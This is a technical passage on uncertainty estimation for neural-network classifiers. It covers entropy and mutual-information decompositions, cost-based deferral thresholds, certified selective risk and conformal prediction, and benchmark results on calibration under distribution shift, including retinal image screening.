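An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. If $M$ networks give predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar{p}$, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

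Researchers usually treat predictive entropy as total uncertainty and the members' average entropy as its aleatoric part. The difference between the two is mutual information, which Jain and Bates used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that a scan shows disease. The table gives the scores, in bits, for three scans.

| Five estimates | Average | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
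|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

A single estimate of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.286 bits. With mixed estimates, the average member entropy is $(4 \times 0.286 + 1)/5 = 0.43$ bits, which leaves 0.57 bits of mutual information. When all five networks give 0.95, both total and epistemic uncertainty are low. If that patient is healthy, all five networks are wrong, and no score computed from their estimates can detect the error, because a patient with the disease could produce the same five estimates.

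For numerical predictions, the variance formula for deep ensembles gives a similar split. Suppose five networks estimate the thickness of a retina at 290, 295, 300, 305 and 310 micrometres, each with a noise variance of 100. The aleatoric part is 100 and the epistemic part is 50. The total variance is 150, so the standard deviation is about 12 micrometres.

### The score a gate needs

The decision to accept a prediction depends on its total chance of error. When the networks' average prediction is 0.5, either answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, whether the networks all predict 0.5 or contradict one another. A gate that used only mutual information would stop the scan on which they contradict one another and accept the ambiguous scan on which they all predict 0.5.

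*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found the same weakness in a large comparison on ImageNet photographs. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes, was the best of 18 methods at recognising corrupted images, though it had the advantage of being tuned on corruptions of the same kind and strength. On ordinary test images, it could not separate the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones.

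The right measure of total uncertainty depends on how bad different mistakes are. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that variance is the right measure when the loss is squared error, and entropy is right when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth. If every wrong answer is equally bad, the same reasoning leads to one minus the highest averaged probability. This measure ranks cases in the same order as entropy when there are two classes, but not always when there are more. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an entropy of 1 bit and a 50% chance of error, while probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have a higher entropy, 1.37 bits, but a lower chance of error, 40%.

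On familiar images, most of the elaborate methods that Mucsányi and colleagues tested separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as an ordinary network, with an AUROC within 0.014 of the network's. Two methods that train a single network to output a distribution over class probabilities did considerably better. They lost that advantage when the test also counted the accuracy of the accepted answers, because they were less accurate overall.

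Epistemic uncertainty is more useful for deciding whether labelling more scans would help. This use depends on mutual information measuring the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove, but several groups dispute that it does.

### The dispute over splitting entropy

A common way to represent complete ignorance about a patient's probability of disease is to treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Almost all of a model's uncertainty should then be epistemic. But Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, point out that the entropy split assigns 0.72 bits to aleatoric uncertainty and only 0.28 to mutual information, its epistemic part. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model considers 0 and 1 equally likely and rules out every probability in between. They conclude that mutual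 information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

A gate on single predictions should arguably catch conflict, so this objection matters more for decisions about collecting data. In another of their examples, mutual information is harder to defend for either purpose. It is 0.04 bits when the plausible probabilities are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, but 0.08 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, a range of the same width.

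Wimmer and colleagues also question whether total uncertainty is the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Before training, a model has no information from the data, so total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If the two have the same maximum, the aleatoric part must be zero, however noisy the data are. The difference between total and epistemic uncertainty would then be at best a lower bound on the true noise. Average member entropy has a related problem because it estimates the noise from the current model, and that estimate is poor when the model is poor.

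Their experiments showed some of the expected confusion between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. As they increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images, the aleatoric estimate should have risen towards a constant, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. They also shrank images to three pixels by three, which ruined accuracy, but the epistemic estimate of a ten-member ensemble stayed very low. When tested on polygons after training on rectangles, a Laplace approximation put almost all the extra uncertainty in the epistemic part, while a deep ensemble raised both parts. The split therefore depends on the method that produced the predictions as well as on the data.

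*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a less drastic reading of mutual information, as an estimate of how much entropy would fall if the model received unlimited data. Its experiments used models that were simple enough for exact Bayesian calculation and guaranteed to converge to the truth with enough data. Even then, the estimate could be far off, because a model trained on few examples simulates future data badly. The estimate was closer to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters, which may explain why mutual information helps in choosing examples to label.

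Measurements on large networks support the critics. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods on ImageNet and found rank correlations between the two parts of the uncertainty from 0.78 to 0.99. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, eleven of the twelve methods exceeded 0.93. Some correlation is unavoidable, since ambiguous kinds of image are also rarer in ImageNet. To estimate how much, the team compared disagreement among human labellers with the networks' epistemic estimates and found a correlation of at most 0.45. The rest must come from the way the formulas split the uncertainty. The Mahalanobis distance and the confidence of an ordinary network had a correlation of only 0.15, so an operator can get nearly separate signals by using two different tools.

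Part of the problem is that a small ensemble cannot produce every combination of mutual information and average member entropy, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows. If five networks are all certain about a choice between two classes, mutual information can only be 0 bits when they agree, 0.72 when one differs and 0.97 when two do. For a value in between, at least one network must be less certain, which also raises average member entropy. The two quantities constrain each other in this way whenever average member entropy is below $1/N$ bits for $N$ members, or 0.2 bits for five.

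Suppose four networks give a probability of 1 and the fifth gives 0.9. Average member entropy is 0.094 bits and mutual information is 0.048, so most of the uncertainty counts as aleatoric under the formula, although four of the five networks show none. Very confident predictions all fall in this region, and larger networks make more of them. In tests with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest. Adding ensemble members raised that share. Christensen and colleagues do not attribute the whole decline to this constraint, and they have proved the exact shape of the impossible region only for two classes.

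### Proposed replacements

A group led by Kajetan Schweighofer proposed comparing the members with one another instead of with their average. The comparison uses the KL divergence, familiar from variational inference:

$$\mathrm{EPKL} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\bigl[p_i\,\|\,p_j\bigr]$$

Gillis and Trappenberg note that mutual information can stay low even when members with spread-out predictions disagree substantially, and that EPKL is more sensitive to such differences. EPKL is also less stable, because the KL divergence grows without limit as one member's probability for a class approaches zero while another gives that class a high probability. For the five mixed estimates above, EPKL is 1.5 bits. If the confident estimates move from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.999 and 0.001, EPKL rises to 4.0 bits, while mutual information rises only from 0.57 to 0.79.

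The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL with a maximum of 1 bit, removes the instability. Averaged over all pairs, it rises from 0.29 to 0.41 in the same example. Gillis and Trappenberg say only tests can establish whether it is the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. The number of comparisons in pairwise measures also grows with the square of the ensemble size. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) instead measures uncertainty separately for each class.

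Variance-gated measures are quicker to compute. Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, take the two most probable classes, $i$ and $j$, and divide the gap between their average probabilities $\mu$ by the sum of their standard deviations $\sigma$ across members:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sigma_i + \sigma_j}$$

If four networks estimate the probability of disease at 0.95 and a fifth at 0.5, the averages are 0.86 and 0.14 and both standard deviations are 0.18, so the ratio is 2. An operator who requires a ratio above 1 would accept this prediction, and one who requires 3 would defer it. The ratio fails if all the networks give 0.52, because the small gap is then divided by almost nothing and the result is enormous. A second score corrects this by including the top probability itself:

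$$\mathrm{GMU} = 1 - \mu_i\bigl(1 - e^{-\mathrm{SNR}}\bigr)$$

This score is 0.48 when all five networks give 0.52, 0.26 for the four-to-one example, and 0.05 when all five give 0.95. It reaches 1 for both scans with an average of 0.5, so a gate that uses it would stop the ambiguous scan as well as the disputed one. The evidence is preliminary. On CIFAR-10 with dropout, the variance-gated and standard measures agreed on roughly the 1,500 most uncertain of 10,000 images, and nobody has compared them on the standard tests of distribution shift. Gillis and colleagues also saw the members of some last-layer ensembles converge on nearly the same predictions during long training, and no formula can recover the disagreement lost this way.

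### A threshold from costs

An operator can avoid most of this dispute when deciding whether to accept a single prediction, because that decision needs only the total chance of error and the price of each outcome. Let $q$ be the probability that the prediction is wrong, $c_{\text{error}}$ the cost of an error and $c_{\text{defer}}$ the cost of passing the case to a person. Accepting costs $q \times c_{\text{error}}$ on average, and deferring costs $c_{\text{defer}}$. Deferral is cheaper when

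$$q > \frac{c_{\text{defer}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

If a wrong referral costs 50 times as much as a specialist's reading, the operator should defer every case with more than a 2% chance of error to a specialist. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces this rule to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. The rule requires calibrated probabilities. If predictions with a stated 2% chance of error are wrong 10% of the time, the operator accepts cases that a specialist should read.

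Mistakes usually have different costs, so the rule compares the cost of deferral with the expected cost of the best available answer. Suppose missing an urgent case costs 100, an unnecessary urgent referral costs 5 and a specialist's reading costs 2. The system should accept a routine recommendation only if the probability that the case is urgent is below 2%, and an urgent one only if that probability is above 60%. It should defer everything in between. It would accept an urgent recommendation at 70% confidence but defer a routine one at 95%, so the two need different confidence thresholds.

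Chow's rule assumes that the person who receives the case always gets it right, as *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out. For a person who makes errors with probability $q_{\text{person}}$, the operator should compare the two:

$$q_{\text{model}} - q_{\text{person}} > \frac{c_{\text{defer}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) gives the general form of this rule for a trained classifier. With a ratio of 2%, a case on which the model has a 30% chance of error is worth deferring to a specialist with a 10% chance of error, but not to one with a 29% chance.

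An ambiguous image will probably be hard for the specialist too, unless they have other information, such as the photographs and clinical notes that helped the experts at Moorfields. An image that merely differs from the networks' training data may be easy for a specialist who has used the new scanner. Two cases with the same predictive entropy can therefore deserve different treatment, and high mutual information is a reason to expect the specialist to do better than the networks.

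The operator can estimate $q_{\text{person}}$ by training another model on past cases to predict whether the expert's answer matches the true label. If several experts are available and deferral carries no penalty, the best choice is whichever expert or classifier is most likely to be correct, according to *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022). In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag warn that a classifier trained on its own cannot adapt to the expert's strengths and weaknesses. They recommend training the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

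### Coverage and selective risk

Many operators cannot put a price on an error but can say how many errors they would tolerate, or how many cases their staff could read. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the gate accepts input $x$ and 0 if it defers, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell \, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

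Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Other losses can replace the error count. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends this when some classes are much rarer than others, because accuracy alone is then not very informative.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every threshold. Suppose an operator sorts ten scans from least to most uncertain, and the model is wrong on the sixth, ninth and tenth. Accepting the first five gives 50% coverage and no errors. Accepting six gives a selective risk of 1/6, or 17%. Accepting eight lowers the risk to 1/8, or 12.5%, and accepting all ten raises it to 30%. A perfect ranking would place the three errors last and keep the risk at zero up to 70% coverage.

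Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of gate is best for three goals: minimising total cost, maximising coverage while keeping selective risk below a limit, and minimising selective risk while keeping coverage above a limit. This gate accepts inputs whose expected loss is below some threshold, and may need to choose at random among inputs exactly at the threshold. For the two goals that set a limit, any score that ranks the inputs correctly works as well as the true probability of error.

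The area under the risk-coverage curve is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels. Having a single number makes it easy to compare methods, but for a hospital that can defer at most a fifth of its cases, only the part of the curve from 80% coverage upwards is relevant.

### Certifying the threshold

To limit deferrals to 20% of inputs, or 80% coverage, the operator computes the uncertainty of each input in a held-out set and sets the threshold at the 80th percentile, accepting anything below it. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this step coverage calibration. It needs no labels, so the operator can repeat it as soon as enough scans arrive from a new device.

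A limit on selective risk needs labelled cases. The simplest approach is to try many thresholds on the held-out data and choose the most permissive one whose error rate is under the limit, but that threshold may owe its low error rate to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore set out to find a threshold whose true selective risk stays under the limit with a stated probability. Learn then Test, a more general procedure by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For a gate it works as follows:

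1. Choose the highest acceptable selective risk, $\alpha$, and the acceptable probability $\delta$ of certifying a threshold that exceeds it.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strict to permissive, without looking at the calibration data.
3. For each threshold in turn, count the accepted cases and the errors among them. Compute the largest true error rate that is still compatible with this count at confidence $1-\delta$.
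4. Continue while this upper bound is at most $\alpha$, and stop at the first failure. Use the last threshold that passed, or defer every case if none did.

Suppose a hospital has 500 labelled scans held out from training, and chooses $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$. The uncertainty score is the estimated probability of error.

| Accept if score is below | Accepted | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
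|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 3.3% | Pass |
| 0.10 | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.3% | Pass |
| 0.20 | 400 | 15 | 3.8% | 5.3% | Fail, stop |
| 0.30 | 450 | 27 | 6.0% | Not tested | |

The bound is the error rate at which this few errors or fewer would occur only 10% of the time. The hospital should use a threshold of 0.10 and defer 200 of the 500 scans. At 0.20, the observed risk is below 5%, but 400 cases are too few to rule out a true risk above 5%.

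Testing several thresholds usually requires a stricter standard for each one, but testing them in a fixed order removes that need. The procedure can certify a threshold wrongly only if it passes the first one in the list whose true risk exceeds the limit, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on ImageNet with 5,000 calibration images, 1,001 candidate thresholds and a risk limit of 15%. They excluded thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

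Strict limits require a lot of labelled data. Even with no errors, a hospital needs 45 accepted cases to certify a risk of 5% at this confidence, and 230 to certify 1%. The certificate covers the average risk over accepted cases, while the cost rule applies to each case, so a gate with a certified risk of 5% may still accept some scans that have a 20% chance of error.

Conformal prediction gives a different guarantee. In its usual form, it returns a set of classes that contains the true class with probability at least $1-\alpha$. It scores each of $n$ calibration cases by how poorly the true class fits the model's prediction, for example one minus the probability of that class. It takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of these scores as a cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is at or below the cutoff.

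Accepting a prediction only when its set contains a single class does not control selective risk. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the set may miss the right answer in 5% of all cases. If half the cases have a single-class set and all the misses fall among them, the error rate on accepted cases is 10%.

Conformal risk control extends the guarantee to any bounded loss that can only shrink as the threshold becomes stricter. One such loss is the share of all cases that the gate wrongly accepts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that selective accuracy does not qualify, because it can rise or fall as the threshold tightens, as in the example with ten scans. For a loss between 0 and 1, the observed average must be at most $\alpha - (1-\alpha)/n$, or 4.8% for the hospital. A threshold of 0.20 passes with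 15 errors in 500 cases, or 3%, although it failed the test for selective risk. The guarantee is also weaker in that it holds on average over possible calibration sets, not with 90% confidence for the hospital's own set.

### The assumption that shift breaks

These guarantees hold even if the model or its uncertainty score is poor, although a poor score makes the gate defer more cases. They do require the calibration cases and future cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Conformal methods need a slightly weaker condition, exchangeability, which means that every order in which the cases might have arrived is equally likely. A scan from a new device is not exchangeable with 500 scans from the old one, so the certificate remains correct for the old scanner but gives no limit on errors for the new one.

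The guarantee can fail even when no individual prediction becomes less accurate. Suppose the error rate among accepted scans is 1% on one familiar device and 9% on another. If each device supplies half the accepted scans, the selective risk is 5%. If the less reliable device later supplies 80% of them, the risk rises to 7.4%. An operator who knows which device produced each scan can certify a separate threshold for each device, but this requires labelled cases from every device.

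Weighting can also correct for a change in the mix of inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version of conformal prediction that weights each calibration case by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common such an input has become. This restores the guarantee under covariate shift, provided the operator knows the ratio. It offers no help if the new scanner produces images that never occurred in the calibration set, because the ratio then has a zero in the denominator and there are no cases to weight. Nor does it help under concept drift.

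Angelopoulos and Bates bound the effect of gradual drift. Suppose the distribution behind every calibration case differs from the current one by at most $\epsilon$, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then the chance that the set contains the right answer falls by at most about $2\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a 95% guarantee drops to 75%. In practice nobody knows $\epsilon$. Giving more weight to recent cases worked well in a temperature-forecasting example, where the true temperature soon became available, but a hospital may wait months for its labels.

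A gate can include a second threshold that rejects unfamiliar inputs, and Learn then Test can certify both thresholds together. Angelopoulos and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, limiting the detector to rejecting at most 5% of ordinary images. The detector also caught more than 99% of the ImageNet photographs they used as unfamiliar inputs, but the certificate covers only false alarms on ordinary images and doesn't guarantee a minimum detection rate for unfamiliar ones. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept the same limitation for their certified thresholds and report only measured failure rates for shifts absent from the calibration data.

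## How well the estimates track errors under distribution shift

A gate certified on one scanner could still work on another if the uncertainty estimates responded to the change. Three things need separate tests: whether average uncertainty rises on the shifted data, whether wrong answers within that data still get higher uncertainty than right ones, and whether a threshold chosen beforehand keeps its error rate. Large comparisons have found methods that pass one of these tests and fail another.

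### Corrupted photographs

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison in 2019. They trained networks on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies with 16 types of corruption, such as blur, each at five strengths. Their main measure was calibration, which is the most directly relevant to thresholds. If predictions with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time on corrupted images, a confidence threshold means the same thing on those images as on clean ones.

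Calibration got worse for every method as the corruption grew stronger. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the expected calibration error (ECE) for several methods, taken over all corrupted versions of the test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
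| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for an overconfident network. It divides the network's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities, and engineers choose the constant on held-out data from the training distribution. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed more than half of the ordinary network's median calibration error, but it helped much less at the upper quartile, where the shift was stronger. A constant that corrects the overconfidence on clean images is too small for heavily corrupted ones.

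Ensembles had a clear advantage only at strong shift. On CIFAR-10, dropout matched them at the median but had a much larger error at the upper quartile. To check whether ensembles did better simply because ten networks have more weights than one, the team tested single networks with twice as many filters, which were no more accurate or better calibrated at medium and high corruption. Ensembles of up to 50 members helped further, but five members gave most of the benefit.

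Better calibration did not always come with better predictions. On ImageNet, dropout's median calibration error was less than half the ordinary network's, but its median Brier score (summed over the classes) was slightly worse, at 0.754 against 0.733. The ensemble did better than both, at 0.667.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with newer methods and a measure that shows the direction of the error. The signed calibration error drops the absolute value from the ECE:

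$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_s) - \mathrm{conf}(B_s)\bigr)$$

The sum equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence. Overconfidence in one group of predictions can cancel underconfidence in another, but most models erred in the same direction almost everywhere. Subtracting the signed error from the accuracy gives the average confidence, which shows whether uncertainty rose with the shift. Each cell below gives accuracy, then average confidence.

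| Method | Clean images | Corruption strength 3 | Corruption strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5%, 97.0% | 80.5%, 93.3% | 68.9%, 90.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7%, 92.0% | 77.7%, 82.4% | 62.9%, 77.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4%, 94.1% | 83.8%, 86.5% | 73.3%, 80.8% |
| SWAG | 92.1%, 87.9% | 80.6%, 77.5% | 69.6%, 70.8% |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0%, 84.1% | 83.9%, 72.2% | 72.8%, 64.6% |

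Confidence fell for every method, so average uncertainty rose with the shift, but by less than the error rate did. At strength 5, the single network had lost 24 points of accuracy but only 6 points of confidence. An operator who estimated the network's error rate from its confidence would have expected 9% and got 31%. With the deep ensemble, the operator would have expected 19% and got 27%.

SWAG's confidence was close to its accuracy at strength 5, but partly because SWAG was underconfident to begin with. Its confidence was 4 points below its accuracy on clean images, and the shift closed this gap. MultiSWAG's confidence started 10 points below its accuracy and was still too low at strength 5. Measuring calibration at a single level of shift therefore doesn't distinguish a method that becomes less confident under shift from one whose confidence is low everywhere. If confidence is low everywhere,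 a gate with a fixed confidence threshold defers more of the familiar cases that the model would have got right.

### Exceptions beyond photographs

Ovadia and colleagues also tested a network that predicts whether a person will click on an online advertisement. Its inputs include categories, such as codes for the advertiser or the website, that appear and disappear over time. To imitate this, they replaced a growing share of the category values with random ones. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the values were random. Dropout's median calibration error was 0.085, while the ensemble's was 0.100, no better than the ordinary network's 0.097. Temperature scaling made calibration worse, with a median error of 0.113.

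The performance of variational inference varied most between tasks. On handwritten digits it had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set but by far the best Brier scores once the team rotated or moved the digits a long way. On the advertising data it was hard to train, and its calibration error was 0.254. The team could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Ensembles usually came first on the other tasks, so an operator who picked a method from the digit results would have chosen badly for almost all of them.

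Inputs from new classes were harder to recognise than corrupted ones. Most of the digit networks gave confident answers when shown images that were not digits. Other networks learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics and were then tested on posts about ten different topics. Only the ensemble's uncertainty was consistently higher on the new topics.

### Shifts from real applications

Artificial corruption lets researchers control the strength of a shift, but in practice shifts come more often from new places and new people than from effects such as blur. Seligmann and colleagues used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the test data differ from the training data as they would in a real application. The image classifiers had to recognise animals at new camera locations, land use in satellite images from later years, and genetic treatments of cells in new batches of an experiment.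 The text classifiers had to detect toxic comments and predict star ratings by new reviewers. In the sixth task, a network estimated the wealth of areas in Africa from satellite images.

All the classifiers started from pretrained networks. The table gives their accuracy and average confidence on the shifted test data, with confidence again derived from the signed calibration error.

| Task | Single network | Deep ensemble |
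|---|---|---|
| Animals at new camera locations | 70.8%, 84.8% | 75.2%, 76.7% |
| Land use, all regions | 51.8%, 87.1% | 56.9%, 69.7% |
| Land use, region with lowest accuracy | 31.0%, 83.6% | 34.2%, 61.3% |
| Cell treatments in new batches | 8.3%, 34.5% | 12.2%, 18.3% |
| Star ratings by new reviewers | 65.5%, 72.2% | 65.9%, 71.7% |
| Toxic comments, all groups | 91.6%, 92.8% | 91.6%, 92.6% |
| Toxic comments, group with lowest accuracy | 42.0%, 77.3% | 41.9%, 76.8% |

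Ensembles of image classifiers were more accurate than single networks and much less overconfident. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 14 points to less than 2 for the animal photographs. The gap stayed large for land use, and in the hardest region the ensemble's average confidence was 61% when only 34% of its answers were right.

In the comment classifier, the single network's confidence was within about a percentage point of its accuracy over all comments. The dataset groups comments by the people they mention, such as Muslims or LGBTQ people. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the network's average confidence was 77%, but it was right only 42% of the time, while guessing between toxic and harmless would be right about half the time. A gate tuned on all comments would look safe and still accept many wrong answers about this group.

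Often, most of the overconfidence was present even without shift. For the cell images, the single network's calibration error was 0.232 on familiar batches and 0.262 on new ones. Under shift, its error rose from 0.104 to 0.140 for the animal photographs and from 0.049 to 0.067 for star ratings. An operator could have seen most of this overconfidence before deployment by testing on held-out data from the training distribution.

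The results were similar for the wealth estimates, which are numerical predictions. For these, calibration means that 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. The average gap between the stated and actual rates, across several interval sizes, was 0.38 for the single network and 0.28 for the deep ensemble. All the methods were overconfident. Among those that predicted wealth well, rank-1 variational inference, which learns a distribution over a few scaling factors for each layer, had the smallest gap, at 0.21.

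### Ensembles of Bayesian networks

MultiSWAG is an ensemble of SWAG models. Seligmann and colleagues built similar ensembles from dropout, Laplace and variational models.

For the image classifiers, these combinations always did better than a single model of the same type. They improved only slightly on an ordinary deep ensemble, and their calibration was not always better. On the animal photographs, the SWAG combination was more accurate than the deep ensemble (76.2% against 75.2%) but had a higher calibration error (0.033 against 0.019). Averaging more models mainly lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident method but can harm one that is already well calibrated. A last-layer Laplace model was overconfident by 5 points on the same photographs, and an ensemble of such models was underconfident by almost 5.

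The single-network methods, which need less compute, gave uneven results. On the animal photographs, dropout's calibration error was 0.138, almost the same as the ordinary network's 0.140, while SNGP's was 0.160. On the satellite images, SNGP was better calibrated than the ordinary network but less accurate across all regions (41% versus 52%).

Ensembles brought almost no benefit for the two text tasks, as the table of accuracy and confidence shows. Both tasks used DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members converged to the same low-loss region because they all began from the same pretrained weights. The shared start cannot be the whole explanation, because the ensembles of image classifiers improved even though their members also began from one pretrained network, with only the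 last layer initialised differently. The failure might also be specific to DistilBERT, the only text model in the comparison.

Variational inference on the last layer raised the text classifiers' accuracy from 42% to 54% in the hardest group of comments and from 65.5% to 69.5% on the star ratings. But its calibration was no better, and on the star ratings it was overconfident by 15 points, compared with 7 for the ordinary network. SWAG roughly halved the calibration error in the hardest group of comments, from 0.353 to 0.197. It did so by lowering confidence everywhere, and over all comments it was underconfident by 15 points.

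For one dataset of tissue images, the best response to the shift was to adjust the network's batch normalisation layers rather than to use uncertainty estimates. These layers rescale the network's internal signals using averages stored during training, which did not fit the new images. Recomputing the averages from each batch of test images eliminated the gap in accuracy between familiar and shifted data. A hospital that sees high uncertainty or many errors on images from a new scanner should check for this kind of fault before it pays for labels or sends many cases to specialists.

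### Deferring retinal images from another country

Calibration is an indirect test of a gate. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, measured deferral directly. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. The networks classified photographs by whether they showed moderate or worse disease, the level at which international guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist. The team trained them on 35,126 images from the United States, then tested them on 42,670 others from the same source and on 2,929 from India, where clinics used different cameras and the images were noisier.

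The study compared six ways of training one network, plus an ensemble of three networks for each. For every test set, it ranked the images by predictive entropy, deferred the most uncertain share and measured accuracy on the rest. The table shows the error rate before and after deferring half the images. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the share of all errors on Indian images that remained in the accepted half. Deferring images at random would leave 50% of the errors in that half.

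| Method | US images, before and after | Indian images, before and after | Indian errors left in accepted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 11.4%, 4.1% | 13.8%, 12.4% | 45% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 9.1%, 2.6% | 13.2%, 11.9% | 45% |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7%, 2.8% | 12.5%, 7.6% | 30% |
| Variational inference | 14.3%, 5.5% | 15.9%, 7.9% | 25% |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 12.2%, 4.6% | 13.0%, 6.3% | 24% |

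Dropout was the best single-network method on American images but nearly useless as a gate on Indian ones. A clinic that used it to refer half its patients to a specialist would have reduced the error rate among the rest by little more than a percentage point. Variational inference with independent Gaussians was the least accurate method on American images but ranked the errors on Indian images much better, so a comparison on the familiar American data would have favoured the wrong method for gating Indian images.

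Deferring more images sometimes raised the error rate on the rest. When the deferred share increased from 50% to 70%, the deep ensemble's error rate on the remaining Indian images rose from 7.6% to 9.9%. The single network's rose to 14.6%, higher than with no deferral. Some of the most confident predictions were therefore wrong, and a stricter threshold made them a larger share of the accepted images.

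Average uncertainty also did not rise. Band and colleagues tested whether Indian images could be told apart from American ones by their entropy. The AUROC was 0.376 for dropout, 0.417 for the deep ensemble, and below 0.5 for ten of the twelve methods. With those ten, an Indian image usually had lower entropy than an American one, although the networks in the table made more errors on the Indian images.

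The usual measures of quality would not have shown a clinic that dropout's uncertainty could hardly separate right answers from wrong ones. On the Indian images, nearly all the methods met the British health service's standard for automated screening, which requires them to detect 85% of diseased eyes and clear 80% of healthy ones. On the American images, only the dropout methods did. The AUROC for detecting disease was also higher on the Indian images, and differences in the share of diseased eyes did not explain this. Dropout's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but 0.09 is smaller than many of the calibration errors on corrupted photographs.

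The deep ensemble did better than random deferral on the Indian images, although Band and colleagues describe most methods as no better than random there. They base that judgment on the AUROC for disease among the accepted images, which fell for most methods as deferral increased. But this AUROC also depends on which diseased and healthy eyes remain, and it can fall even when deferral removes errors. A clinic that wants to limit wrong decisions needs the error rate. When the deep ensemble deferred half of the Indian images, the accepted half contained 30% of the errors. The figure was 14% on the American images, so the ensemble still lost much of its ability to rank errors.

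### When low uncertainty is correct

In a second test, Band and colleagues removed all severe disease from the training images and tested the networks on 3,524 severe cases. All of these patients needed referral, so every error was a missed case. Dropout classified 86.4% of the cases correctly, and 99.5% of those that remained after the more uncertain half was deferred. The same deferral raised accuracy from 74.4% to 93.2% for the single network and from 74.5% to 89.8% for the deep ensemble.

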